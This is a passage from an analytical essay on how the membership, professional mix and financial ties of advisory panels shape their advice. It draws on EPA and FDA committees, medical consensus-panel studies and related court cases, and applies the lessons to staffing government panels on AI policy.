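The agency also cut back the help its advisers received. In October 2018 it disbanded a panel that was helping the clean air committee review limits on fine particles, and dropped plans for a similar panel on ozone. Members of the disbanded panel met anyway and recommended a stricter limit. Most of the official committee advised keeping the existing limit, and in 2020 the EPA did so. After the Biden administration replaced the committee, a majority of the new members recommended a stricter limit, and in 2024 the EPA cut it from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The new members gave different advice on much the same question, but the agency's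 leaders had also changed and researchers had published more evidence.

The grant rule lasted a little over two years. By mid-2019, all three lawsuits against it had failed in the lower courts or looked likely to. But in February 2020 a federal judge in New York struck the rule down, and two appeals courts soon revived the other two lawsuits. The EPA chose not to appeal the New York ruling.

In March 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of the agency's Science Advisory Board and clean air committee, more than 40 people. He said he was restoring scientific integrity after his predecessors had politicised the appointments, and he invited the dismissed members to reapply. Some called it a purge. Two sued, arguing among other things that the new committees lacked industry representation, but in 2022 a judge refused to block the committees' work. In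 January 2025 the second Trump administration also dismissed the members of both committees, saying it was undoing the politicisation that Regan had introduced.

Both administrations therefore described a mass dismissal of advisers as a repair. Each could point to real faults in what it had inherited, and GAO's findings supported Regan's case. But advisers who expect to lose their seats after each change of president have less reason to start long reviews, and the public has more reason to see them as merely the president's people.

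### The Climate Working Group, 2025

In early 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright's department recruited a new climate advisory panel of five authors known for doubting mainstream climate science. The panel wrote a report on how greenhouse gas emissions affect the US climate and sent it to the EPA in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

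The group's stated purpose was to "provide clarity and balance". This treats balance as a property of all the advice a government receives. If the main climate assessments come from scientists who broadly agree, a panel of five sceptics might correct for them, even though the panel would not be balanced by itself. An official who has ten reports from one side may reasonably ask for one from the other. But the same official chooses which report to act on, and if she also keeps the new panel secret, its opponents can't point out mistakes before she relies on its report.

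The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) objected that the department had hidden the group's existence for months and published none of its records except the report. It also said that the department had chosen every member for scepticism, and that none agreed with the scientific consensus on the effects of climate change. Giving all five seats to a small minority of scientists looks like a clear case of false balance, at least if we judge the panel by itself.

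The EPA had already used the report in its proposal to remove greenhouse gases from vehicle emission standards, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda*.

The government argued that FACA didn't apply because the group had merely "assembled to exchange facts or information". Judge William Young disagreed in September 2025 but declined to issue a preliminary injunction, because he found no irreparable injury, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). In January 2026 he ordered the department to release more records, including the names of federal employees who had commented on the report.

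Young entered his final judgment on 30 January. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* summarises it: the group had not been exempt from FACA, the government had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information by releasing records, and the EPA was no longer a defendant because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken the Act. The plaintiffs won, but about eight months after the report had reached the EPA, and the judgment did not restrict the agency.

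The ruling also offers less guidance on balance than it may seem to. Friedman reported that, according to Young, the department hadn't denied failing to hold open meetings or to assemble a balance of viewpoints, and he wrote that these violations were "now established as a matter of law". He therefore didn't have to decide how many mainstream climate scientists would have been enough, the question that troubled judges in the earlier cases.

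### Five ways to tilt a panel

Officials in these disputes had several ways to influence the advice they received, and balance rules guard against some of these methods much better than others.

Officials can remove every member of a committee at once, as Kennedy did with ACIP and as two administrations did at the EPA. FACA's balance rule applies only to the replacements, once they are appointed, so an agency that dismisses its AI advisers and leaves the seats empty may not break it. Fixed terms set by statute, with dismissal only for misconduct, would protect members better. The British principles would slow the dismissal of a single adviser like Nutt but don't forbid it, and removing one of about thirty members barely affects a council's balance.

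A new eligibility rule is the easiest method to challenge, because the agency has to write it down and an identifiable group loses its seats. Even a rule that sounds neutral can exclude one side more than another. If an agency barred anyone with AI company funding from its AI panel, it would lose many of the people who know the newest models best, and if it barred anyone funded by the philanthropies that pay for research on catastrophic risk, it would lose much of the safety field. Either rule could have an honest purpose, since funding may well influence advice, but a court following the First Circuit could ask the agency to justify it.

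Selective renewal is much harder to catch. An official can let the terms of inconvenient members run out and reappoint the others, and within about four years the panel may have a different majority without any dismissals. The balance rule applies in principle to the resulting panel, but each decision looks routine, and the government's lawyers in the vaccine case argue that nobody can challenge individual appointments in court. Something like the EPA's membership grid would help, because it shows when the official has departed from the staff's recommendations and which point of view the panel has lost.

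If an existing panel is too hard to change, an official can leave it in place and commission a parallel one. The balance rule applies to the new panel if it includes outsiders and gives collective advice, as Wright's did. But critics first have to find out that the panel exists, and by then its report may have had its intended effect.

The last method is to narrow the panel's mandate. The balance rule can then help the official, as it did in the case over Reagan's panel of business leaders. An AI panel chartered to study only "documented harms" has little need for anyone who studies loss of control, just as one chartered to study only extinction has little need for a discrimination lawyer. Critics of either panel would have to challenge the mandate itself, which FACA doesn't require to be balanced.

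## How members' professions change what panels recommend

When the EPA's clean air committee changed its advice on fine particles, its members had changed, but so had the agency's leaders and the published research, so it is hard to tell which of these changed the advice. Government panels usually have this problem because nobody puts the same question to a second panel with different members. Medical researchers often do. They can give the same patient descriptions and literature review to a panel of surgeons and a panel of mixed specialists, and compare their answers.

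Most of this research uses appropriateness panels, whose members rate, case by case, whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the standard method for running these panels. The method uses expert judgement to fill gaps in the evidence, because clinical trials often don't exist or don't cover the variety of patients that doctors see.

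### The RAND/UCLA procedure

Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

1. Researchers review the literature and send every member the same summary. It may include weaker studies if there are no good trials.
2. Clinicians and researchers write a list of "indications", which are short descriptions of types of patient. One might be a person with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries and a low surgical risk. Lists have run from about 200 indications to over 3,000.
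3. The organisers recruit between 7 and 15 members, often from names that medical societies put forward.
4. Each member privately rates the treatment for every indication, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). Members ignore cost and imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital.
5. The panel meets for a day or two. Members see how everyone's ratings were spread, and a moderator leads a discussion of the indications they disagree about.
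6. Members privately rate every indication again. Nobody presses them to reach a consensus.

The verdict is based on the second ratings. A treatment is "appropriate" for an indication if the median rating is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6, and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. If the members disagree too much, the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. On a nine-member panel, this usually means that at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. On a fifteen-member panel, the threshold is five at each end. Some panels add a round on whether an appropriate treatment is also necessary, meaning it would be improper not to offer it.

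The usual test misses some obvious splits. Fitch and colleagues give the example of a twelve-member panel on which six people rated a treatment 1 to 3, four rated it 6 and two rated it higher. A panel of that size counts as divided only if four members are at each end of the scale, so this one officially had no disagreement. Under a newer test, a panel is divided if the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its ratings is more than 2.35 plus 1.5 times the gap between the midpoint of those percentiles and 5, the middle of the scale. In the example, the percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, so the distance is 3.7 and the midpoint is 4.15. The threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.85, or about 3.63, so the panel narrowly counts as divided.

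With the median, a small difference between professions can also have a large effect or none, depending on how many seats each profession has. Suppose surgeons rate an operation 7 and other doctors rate it 6. A panel of three surgeons and six others has a median of 6, so it classifies the operation as uncertain. If two more surgeons replace two of the others, the median becomes 7 and the panel classifies the operation as appropriate, though nobody has changed their mind. On a panel of fifteen, the same change would require eight surgeons.

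### Specialist panels and mixed panels

Panels of doctors from a single discipline generally rate a treatment appropriate for more indications than mixed panels do, according to Fitch and colleagues, who cite a 1992 study led by Leape among their evidence. But if a study compares only one panel of each type, it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the members' profession rather than the individuals chosen. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (1998), Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues measured how much panels with the same professional mix differ. They drew three nine-member panels at random from experts nominated by specialist societies, balanced the specialties in each, and had all three rate procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Another three panels rated hysterectomy.

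Any two of the heart panels agreed on whether treatment was inappropriate in 94–96% of scenarios. For hysterectomy, where the evidence was much weaker, they agreed in only 70–88%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's reliability, because panels often agree by chance. Both sets of panels scored only about 0.5 for inappropriate treatment on kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). When the researchers applied the ratings to real patients, the share of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on which panel's ratings they used.

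A gap between two single panels could easily be partly luck, so the case for an effect of profession rests on how often the gap points the same way. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) reports that a panel of nine chiropractors was more likely to rate spinal manipulation appropriate for low back pain than a panel that mixed chiropractors with medical doctors. But both panels rated it inappropriate more often than appropriate, so the chiropractors weren't simply endorsing their own trade.

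*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compares ratings within a single panel, whose members had all read the same material and heard the same discussion. The three vascular surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery at 5.1 on average across 782 indications, while the six other doctors rated it at 4.5. When the panel rated whether surgery was necessary, across 221 indications, the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the other doctors 5.8. The surgeons also agreed more with guidelines from vascular surgeons' societies. Three surgeons are too few to represent their specialty, and the researchers divided the panel into these groups only afterwards. Still, a reader who saw only the panel's verdicts would not have known that the surgeons and the other doctors differed.

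*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it more favourably than those who don't. Members' nationality had no clear effect, and there was little general evidence that any characteristic other than specialty mattered. Hutchings and Raine preferred panels with several specialties because these can take account of more opinions, which is a weaker claim than saying they judge more accurately.

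### The English experiment

The largest experiment in this group used 20 panels, which avoids the problem of comparing only two. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics on formal consensus development* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) analysed ratings from 263 general practitioners (GPs) and 83 mental health professionals. Sixteen groups met in person and four worked by post. Half of the 20 contained only GPs and half were mixed. Among the groups that met, the researchers also varied whether members received a literature review and whether they were to assume realistic or ideal resources. Everyone rated four treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome, across 64 scenarios.

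Profession made the largest difference to ratings. For chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower on the nine-point scale than the mental health professionals did, and behavioural therapy about 0.6 points lower. They rated antidepressants and brief psychodynamic therapy about 0.3 points higher. Age and sex had some statistically significant effects, but Carpenter and colleagues thought these would probably matter only at the margin. That is a reason to expect little change in a panel's technical ratings from balancing men and women, as the European Commission tries to do, though there are other good reasons to do it.

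GPs gave similar ratings whether or not their group included mental health professionals. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, found that members of mixed groups disagreed no more than members of GP-only groups. This makes sense because people in the same profession already disagreed a lot. After Carpenter and colleagues accounted for profession and everything else they measured, individual ratings still had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which was larger than any of the gaps between GPs and mental health professionals.

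The experiment has limits too. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. Most were ordinary practitioners chosen at random, whereas governments usually look for eminent ones. And the conditions were ones whose causes are unclear, so Carpenter and colleagues warn that the results might not hold for better-understood diseases. (That restriction is less worrying for anyone interested in AI.)

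### Self-interest, knowledge or selection

Surgeons may favour surgery because they earn money and status from it. They may also know more about it, having seen many recoveries that other doctors never hear about. Or people who already believe in surgery may be more likely to become surgeons. An official should discount the surgeons' ratings if self-interest explains this preference, but should probably give them extra weight if it comes from knowledge.

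Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) provide some of the best evidence for telling these apart. They asked 1,058 doctors in five US states when it was appropriate to give heart attack patients an angiogram, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. For complicated cases, cardiologists were more favourable to angiography than primary care doctors, whether or not the cardiologists performed invasive procedures themselves, which suggests that knowledge explains at least part of the difference. For uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed such procedures were more favourable than those who didn't. General knowledge of heart disease can't explain that difference very well, because both groups are heart specialists.

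Doctors' views also varied by workplace. Those at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery were more favourable to angiograms in uncomplicated cases. Those employed by health maintenance organisations, which are insurers that provide care themselves and usually benefit from doing fewer procedures, were less favourable. Self-interest could explain both results, but so could habit, since people may come to see what their colleagues do every day as normal. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether doctors adopted their employers' views or chose employers they already agreed with.

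Selection almost certainly contributed to the English results, because the researchers recruited some of their mental health professionals from an association for behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists. These people could be expected to think well of cognitive behavioural therapy. They probably also knew more about it than a typical GP, and they had built careers on it, so selection, knowledge and professional interest would all lead to the same rating.

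Hutchings and Raine report a related but opposite pattern, in which people whose performance would be judged by a set of criteria are more critical of those criteria than other people are. A doctor might object because the criteria threaten her, or because she knows how they go wrong on a busy ward. I would expect an AI company's engineer to be similarly critical of a proposed safety test.

### Which panel is right?

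None of these comparisons shows that a mixed panel gives better advice. If the vascular surgeons on the aneurysm panel were right, following the full panel's judgments could have denied some patients a useful operation.

Later evidence can sometimes show whether a panel's ratings were right. A RAND panel first rated carotid surgery, which clears an artery in the neck to prevent strokes, in 1984, when researchers had completed only one randomised trial of it. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, found that the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. However, those indications covered only about 30% of the operations performed in 1981. The comparison also tested just one panel, so it doesn't show whether a panel with a different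 professional mix would have done worse.

Adding a profession to a panel doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In the English experiment, the researchers checked the groups' verdicts against published studies. The groups that met agreed with the research in only 51% of scenarios, and GP-only groups agreed with it more often than mixed groups did. Groups were also more likely to agree with it if they had received a literature review, or if it matched what clinicians already believed. Published research can be wrong about particular patients, so disagreeing with it isn't always a mistake.

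Experts' ratings may also not reflect what they know about outcomes. In *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) asked experts to estimate how likely patients were to suffer outcomes such as a stroke, with and without carotid surgery. They used these estimates to calculate how appropriate the surgery was for 45 indications, and compared the results with the same experts' overall ratings. The correlation was significant and positive for only two of the eight experts. Yet the experts' relative forecasts for common indications matched observed stroke rates very well. The experts seem to have known a good deal about outcomes that they didn't use, or didn't use consistently, in their overall ratings.

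### Patients and other non-specialists

Medical panels increasingly include people who aren't doctors, which makes them somewhat more like government panels. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) asked patients and health professionals to rate from 1 to 9 how important it was for researchers to measure certain outcomes or for surgeons to discuss certain facts with patients. These questions are largely about what matters to people, so the ratings can't be checked against a correct answer.

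How much the two groups differed depended on the topic. Among the ten items each group ranked highest, patients and professionals shared nine for breast reconstruction but only five for colorectal cancer surgery and four for oesophageal cancer surgery. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either their own group's ratings or both groups'. Patients and professionals who saw both groups' ratings then agreed on whether to keep 74–94% of items, compared with 65–82% among those who saw only their own group's. An earlier report on the oesophageal trial, Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues' *Core outcome set development* (2013), suggests that professionals were willing to learn from patients. Professionals rated 21 items as important after seeing patients' views, compared with 16 after seeing only other professionals' views.

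If an organiser instead pools everyone's ratings, the result depends on how many people come from each group. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who run these exercises, notes that the groups could be weighted but that it is hard to decide what the weights should be. An official who fills a panel has the same problem, and sets the weights, often without noticing, by deciding how many seats each group gets.

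Researchers have also applied the RAND/UCLA procedure slightly beyond treatment decisions. In *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding*, 14 people rated advice on obtaining consent from participants in clinical studies. They were five patient representatives, three investigators, three ethics experts, two people from the drug industry and a regulator. In the first round they rated 34 recommendations appropriate, 19 uncertain and none inappropriate. So a panel with such varied interests can use the procedure on something like policy. But there was no second panel of different people for comparison, so we can't tell how much the mix of members affected the ratings.

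Newer studies have not made such comparisons much easier. *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels*, by Sparks, Klamerus and colleagues, reviewed 12 online panels published between 2009 and 2019. Only five used the full RAND/UCLA procedure, and five didn't report how the organisers found their members.

### What carries over to AI

The medical finding that applies best to AI panels is that people tend to think well of the methods they use. This could bias an engineer who builds autonomous agents and is asked whether companies should release them, and it could equally bias a researcher who designs safety tests and is asked whether the law should require them. An official who worries only about the engineer's bias is applying the medical evidence selectively.

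The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI. In Field's survey, safety researchers and industry professionals differed by two points on a five-point scale, or half the length of the scale, about whether people overstate catastrophic risks. The largest gap in the English experiment was about 15% of the scale. The comparison is rough because Field's question was about as divisive as he could have asked, and his respondents were not a random sample. But it gives no reason to think that professional differences matter less in AI.

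Job titles are an unreliable guide to opinion in surgery, and a worse one in AI. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* (Chan, Brindis and colleagues, 2011) compared 85 practising cardiologists with an official panel on 68 indications. As a group, the cardiologists agreed with the panel on 84% of the indications. Individually, their agreement with it ranged from almost none beyond chance (a weighted kappa of 0.05) to substantial (0.76). One cardiologist therefore can't represent the views of the whole profession, and a single machine learning professor is even less likely to represent those of the field.

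Medical organisers sometimes choose panel members for their outlook. The ten-member panel behind *Guidance for post-discharge care following acute kidney injury* included two GPs recruited through a professional group concerned with overdiagnosis. These GPs had reason to ask whether patients needed all the follow-up that specialists might recommend. An AI panel could likewise include people who doubt its main assumption. The RAND/UCLA manual, by contrast, suggests avoiding people with "rigid views on the subject matter". On an AI panel, this could exclude both the people most certain of catastrophe and those most certain it won't happen, which would make the panel look more moderate than the field.

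Panels with the same professional mix agreed less about hysterectomy than about heart procedures, apparently because the research on hysterectomy was weaker. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is weaker still, so two governments could appoint similar panels and get different answers by chance. Critics shouldn't treat such a difference as good evidence that either government stacked its panel.

Parts of the procedure would suit present-day risks fairly well. A panel could rate, for each of a few hundred specified situations, whether an employer should use hiring software, and researchers could later check how often the software had treated applicants unfairly. Panels can also test forecasts of what AI will be able to do, as the Forecasting Research Institute already does with its experts.

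Catastrophic risk differs from surgery because an appropriateness rating relies on there being many similar patients whose outcomes researchers can count. Nobody will observe a thousand similar attempts to build superhuman AI and record how many ended in disaster. If a panel warns of a catastrophe and none occurs, the panel may have been wrong, the government may have acted on the warning, or everyone may have been lucky. Researchers could still find out whether safety researchers and economists give different advice after reading the same evidence, but they couldn't find out whose ratings of catastrophic risk were right, as later trials did for carotid surgery.

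## How members' financial ties relate to their votes

Cardiologists who perform invasive procedures were more in favor of angiograms in uncomplicated cases than cardiologists who don't. Money might explain this difference, but so might habit. Drug committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow a more direct test, because their members vote in public on a named company's product and declare whether that company pays them. Their votes also matter, because the FDA followed its advisers' recommendations in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

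### Disclosure, waivers and recusal

Members who serve on a US panel in an individual capacity are usually special government employees, so a criminal conflict-of-interest statute applies to them. They may not take part in a "particular matter" that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their own finances or those of a spouse or child, however small the sum. Representative members are exempt.

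GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes how the FDA applies this. Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form listing investments, contracts, grants and other links to the topic. If staff find a conflict, they can recuse the member from the meeting, or grant a waiver if the agency's need for the member outweighs the conflict or the interest is too small to affect the member's advice. The FDA must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

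A member can also have an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with someone at the company, which might make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality. The FDA can still authorise that member to take part, but it doesn't publish these authorisations.

The FDA invited an average of about 29 members to each of 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. It recused members 15 times, roughly 3% of invitations, and granted one waiver. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it should have recused more members, because the agency hadn't finalised its guidance on how it makes these decisions more than 13 years after Congress required it to.

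The criminal statute might not restrict members of many AI panels. It applies only to particular matters, which under federal ethics regulations must focus on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them, rather than on broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. If a panel advised on whether one company should release a model, a member with shares in that company would need a waiver or have to step aside. The same member could probably stay if the panel advised on how AI will change work over the next decade. Advice on licensing the few companies that train the largest models would be harder to classify, though those companies do look like an identifiable class.

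### Two decades of FDA votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. They worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers, so they had a position of their own. An official reads out members' ties at the start of each meeting. From the transcripts, Lurie and colleagues recorded whether each tie was to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) or to a competitor, and its type and value if the official gave them. At 73% of meetings, at least one voting participant declared a tie.

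Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a drug. Lurie and colleagues picked one question from each, and whoever entered the votes couldn't see members' financial ties. Members' votes differ only when a vote is split, so the comparisons of individual members rest on 18 meetings for ties to competitors and 11 for ties to sponsors. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug than members without them. Members with ties to the sponsor were, if anything, less likely to vote for it, but 11 meetings are too few to tell.

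Excluding everyone with a financial tie wouldn't have changed the result of any vote. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because removing anyone from a panel that unanimously supports a drug shrinks the margin.

At a 2005 meeting, held too late to be included in the study, a committee considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the conflicted members' votes had been excluded, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

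The FDA commissioned a follow-up from a contractor, ERG, which covered votes up to 2008 and found no statistically significant relationship. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, then used a much larger set of data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors:

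| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 0.005 |

If members without ties split evenly on a drug, these odds would mean that about 60% of members tied only to the sponsor voted for it, as did 83% of those who sat only on the sponsor's advisory boards. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, also tended to vote more favourably. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors tended to vote less favourably than members with no ties.

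The figures of 1.49 and 1.16 are fairly close, and the fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't show that the two groups differ. If they do, one explanation is that a person with several clients depends less on any one of them.

Later work found a less clear relationship. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Using a broader definition, they found that members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had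 three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

Studies of medical reviews and recommendations have similar findings. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of reviews on sugary drinks. Authors with industry ties were five times more likely than others to report no link between the drinks and weight gain. In articles on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, authors who recommended the drug were 4.3 times more likely to have financial conflicts than those who took an unfavourable view of it.

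### Why a tie may not have changed a vote

A company that wants advice on a new drug will probably hire doctors who already think the drug is promising, and those doctors would have voted for it anyway. This could explain much of the large figure for advisory boards. It could explain even more of the figure for public speakers, since Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting.

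A member's expertise can also explain both the tie and the vote. Companies want to hire people who understand the disease, and those people may judge a drug differently because they know more. To address this, *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses a statistical model to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias associated with the ties. That helps, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how a skilled, unbiased member would vote.

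The results on competitors are the best reason to doubt that payments change votes. If members simply voted in the interest of whoever paid them, a member paid by a rival company should want the FDA to reject the drug. Lurie and colleagues found the opposite, and suggested that any tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. If so, the member would have voted the same way without the payment, but an official who wants a balanced panel should still consider that attitude.

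None of this shows that money is harmless. The FDA recuses some of the people with the largest interests, so researchers never see how they would have voted. Members may also fail to declare some of their ties. Comparing the same members' votes before and after they took a company's money would give better evidence, but the company might have chosen people who were already changing their minds.

### The tobacco committee

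In 2009 Congress created a twelve-member committee to advise the FDA on tobacco, starting with menthol cigarettes. Three members represented the industry and couldn't vote. Congress barred anyone who had taken money from a tobacco business in the previous 18 months from the nine voting seats, but set no special rule about money from the industry's opponents.

Two cigarette companies, Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, sued in 2011 over three of the committee's voting members, Neal Benowitz, Jack Henningfield and the chair, Jonathan Samet. All three had financial ties to drug companies that sold quit-smoking products, and all three had testified against cigarette makers. Lawyers had named Benowitz as a witness in 585 pending cases, Henningfield in 350 and Samet in two. Later that year the committee reported that taking menthol cigarettes off the market would benefit public health.

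The FDA had repeatedly cleared the three members to work on menthol. A government ethics official had reasoned that even a ban on menthol cigarettes wouldn't predictably raise demand for quitting aids. Leon (2014), in *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, rejected this reasoning because the committee's report expected many menthol smokers to try to quit. On the court cases, he wrote that Benowitz and Henningfield had "a financial incentive in protecting their opinions". He ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the menthol report.

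CSP Daily News' *Ethics violations force changes* reported that the FDA rescreened every voting member under criteria the agency considered stricter. Four left, including Samet, according to AP's *4 members of FDA tobacco panel leave after ruling on conflicts*. Benowitz and Henningfield had already left, so the companies' case had not concerned three of the four. In a statement quoted by the advocacy group ACSH, the FDA said that in other circumstances it would have had strong reasons to consider letting them stay.

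The companies lost on appeal in January 2016. Williams (2016), in *Lorillard, Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin., et al*, wrote for a three-judge panel that they had no standing to sue. The FDA hadn't issued a final rule on menthol, and would only have to "consider" the committee's report if it did. The companies had no evidence that the members had misused confidential information, and little to suggest that the report had helped anyone testify against them. The judges threw out Leon's ruling without deciding whether he was right about the conflicts.

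Myers (2016), in *In Victory for Health, Appellate Court Overturns Misguided Ruling*, welcomed the decision on behalf of an anti-smoking group, while WLF's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* describes it as a setback. WLF, a legal group that had filed a brief supporting the tobacco companies, had warned that the government's argument would in effect end meaningful court enforcement of laws on impartial decision-making. That warning goes a bit far, since the companies could still have complained of bias if the FDA had adopted a rule. But it could easily be true of AI panels whose reports never lead to a rule. An AI company that objected to a panel member's ties would probably have to wait for a government decision that harmed it.

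Waivers make it even harder to sue. The cigarette companies' lawyer admitted that the companies might have had no claim if the FDA had acknowledged the conflicts and waived them.

### Financial ties in AI

Candidates for an AI panel can have several kinds of tie, and the conflict rules were not written with most of them in mind:

| Tie | What the member could lose | Would the financial conflict rules apply? |
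|---|---|---|
| A job or shares at an AI company | Salary, or the value of the shares | Usually, if the panel is considering a particular matter |
| A company's research grants, computing power or early access to models | The next grant, or the access | Sometimes, if the relationship is continuing |
| Philanthropic grants for work on catastrophic risk | Future grants, if the panel concludes that the risk is small | Rarely |
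| Grants or donations for advocacy on present-day harm | Future funding, if the panel concludes that the harm is minor | Rarely |
| Public commitments, such as forecasts or signed open letters | Reputation | No, unless someone pays for the opinions |

Computing power and early access to models deserve more attention than their cash value suggests. A researcher who tests unreleased models may need a company's permission to do her work. Even if she owns no shares and has received no money, the company could withdraw her access after a critical report.

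Pham-Kanter's result is a reason to prefer researchers who work with several AI companies if the panel is comparing the companies' products. It is less useful if the panel is deciding whether all the companies should need a licence, because they might all oppose it, whereas in drug votes a competitor usually has something to gain when the sponsor loses.

Philanthropic money is harder to judge. R Street's *Federal judge to FDA* complained that organisations committed to a tobacco-free society co-opt experts with their funding, and a critic could say the same about foundations that pay for research on catastrophic risk. A foundation doesn't sell anything, so it wouldn't profit from a panel's warning, but its grantees depend on its continued belief that the problem is serious. People at a civil rights group depend in the same way on donors who care about biased hiring software. An official who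 asks about one of these kinds of funding should ask about the other.

Some of these ties will be indirect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied these representatives on the FDA's drug committees. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11% of meetings, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Members often didn't mention these groups at the meeting, and nobody was required to tell the public who funded the groups. The section covering such links, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the FDA's disclosure form.

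Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the links affected votes. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports stronger evidence that votes are related to expertise or associations with advocacy groups than to financial interests. An AI panel should therefore ask its members who funds their organisations as well as who pays them.

Public commitments raise a separate issue, because someone who has told newspapers that AI will probably kill everyone, or that the idea is ridiculous, may find it embarrassing to change her mind. The cigarette companies similarly argued that the three members had "already made up" their minds, but Leon found the financial ties sufficient and didn't rule on that argument. Treating published opinions as conflicts would be a mistake on an AI panel because it would exclude many of the people who have thought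 hardest about the subject. The official also needs to know candidates' opinions to balance the panel.

### Taking away the vote

A ban on ties to AI companies would deprive a panel of much of its inside knowledge, such as which safety tests a model failed before release. Similarly, an FDA committee once discussed the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist present, partly because its only one had a conflict of interest. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval rose, which critics of industry influence would not have wanted. The law may not have caused the increase in approval votes, since other things may have changed at the same time.

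In *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005), many FDA advisers were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic about finding experts without ties, because on seven of the 16 committees they studied, 20% or fewer of members' appearances involved a declared tie. Finding such experts may be harder in AI, where a few companies control access to the most advanced systems.

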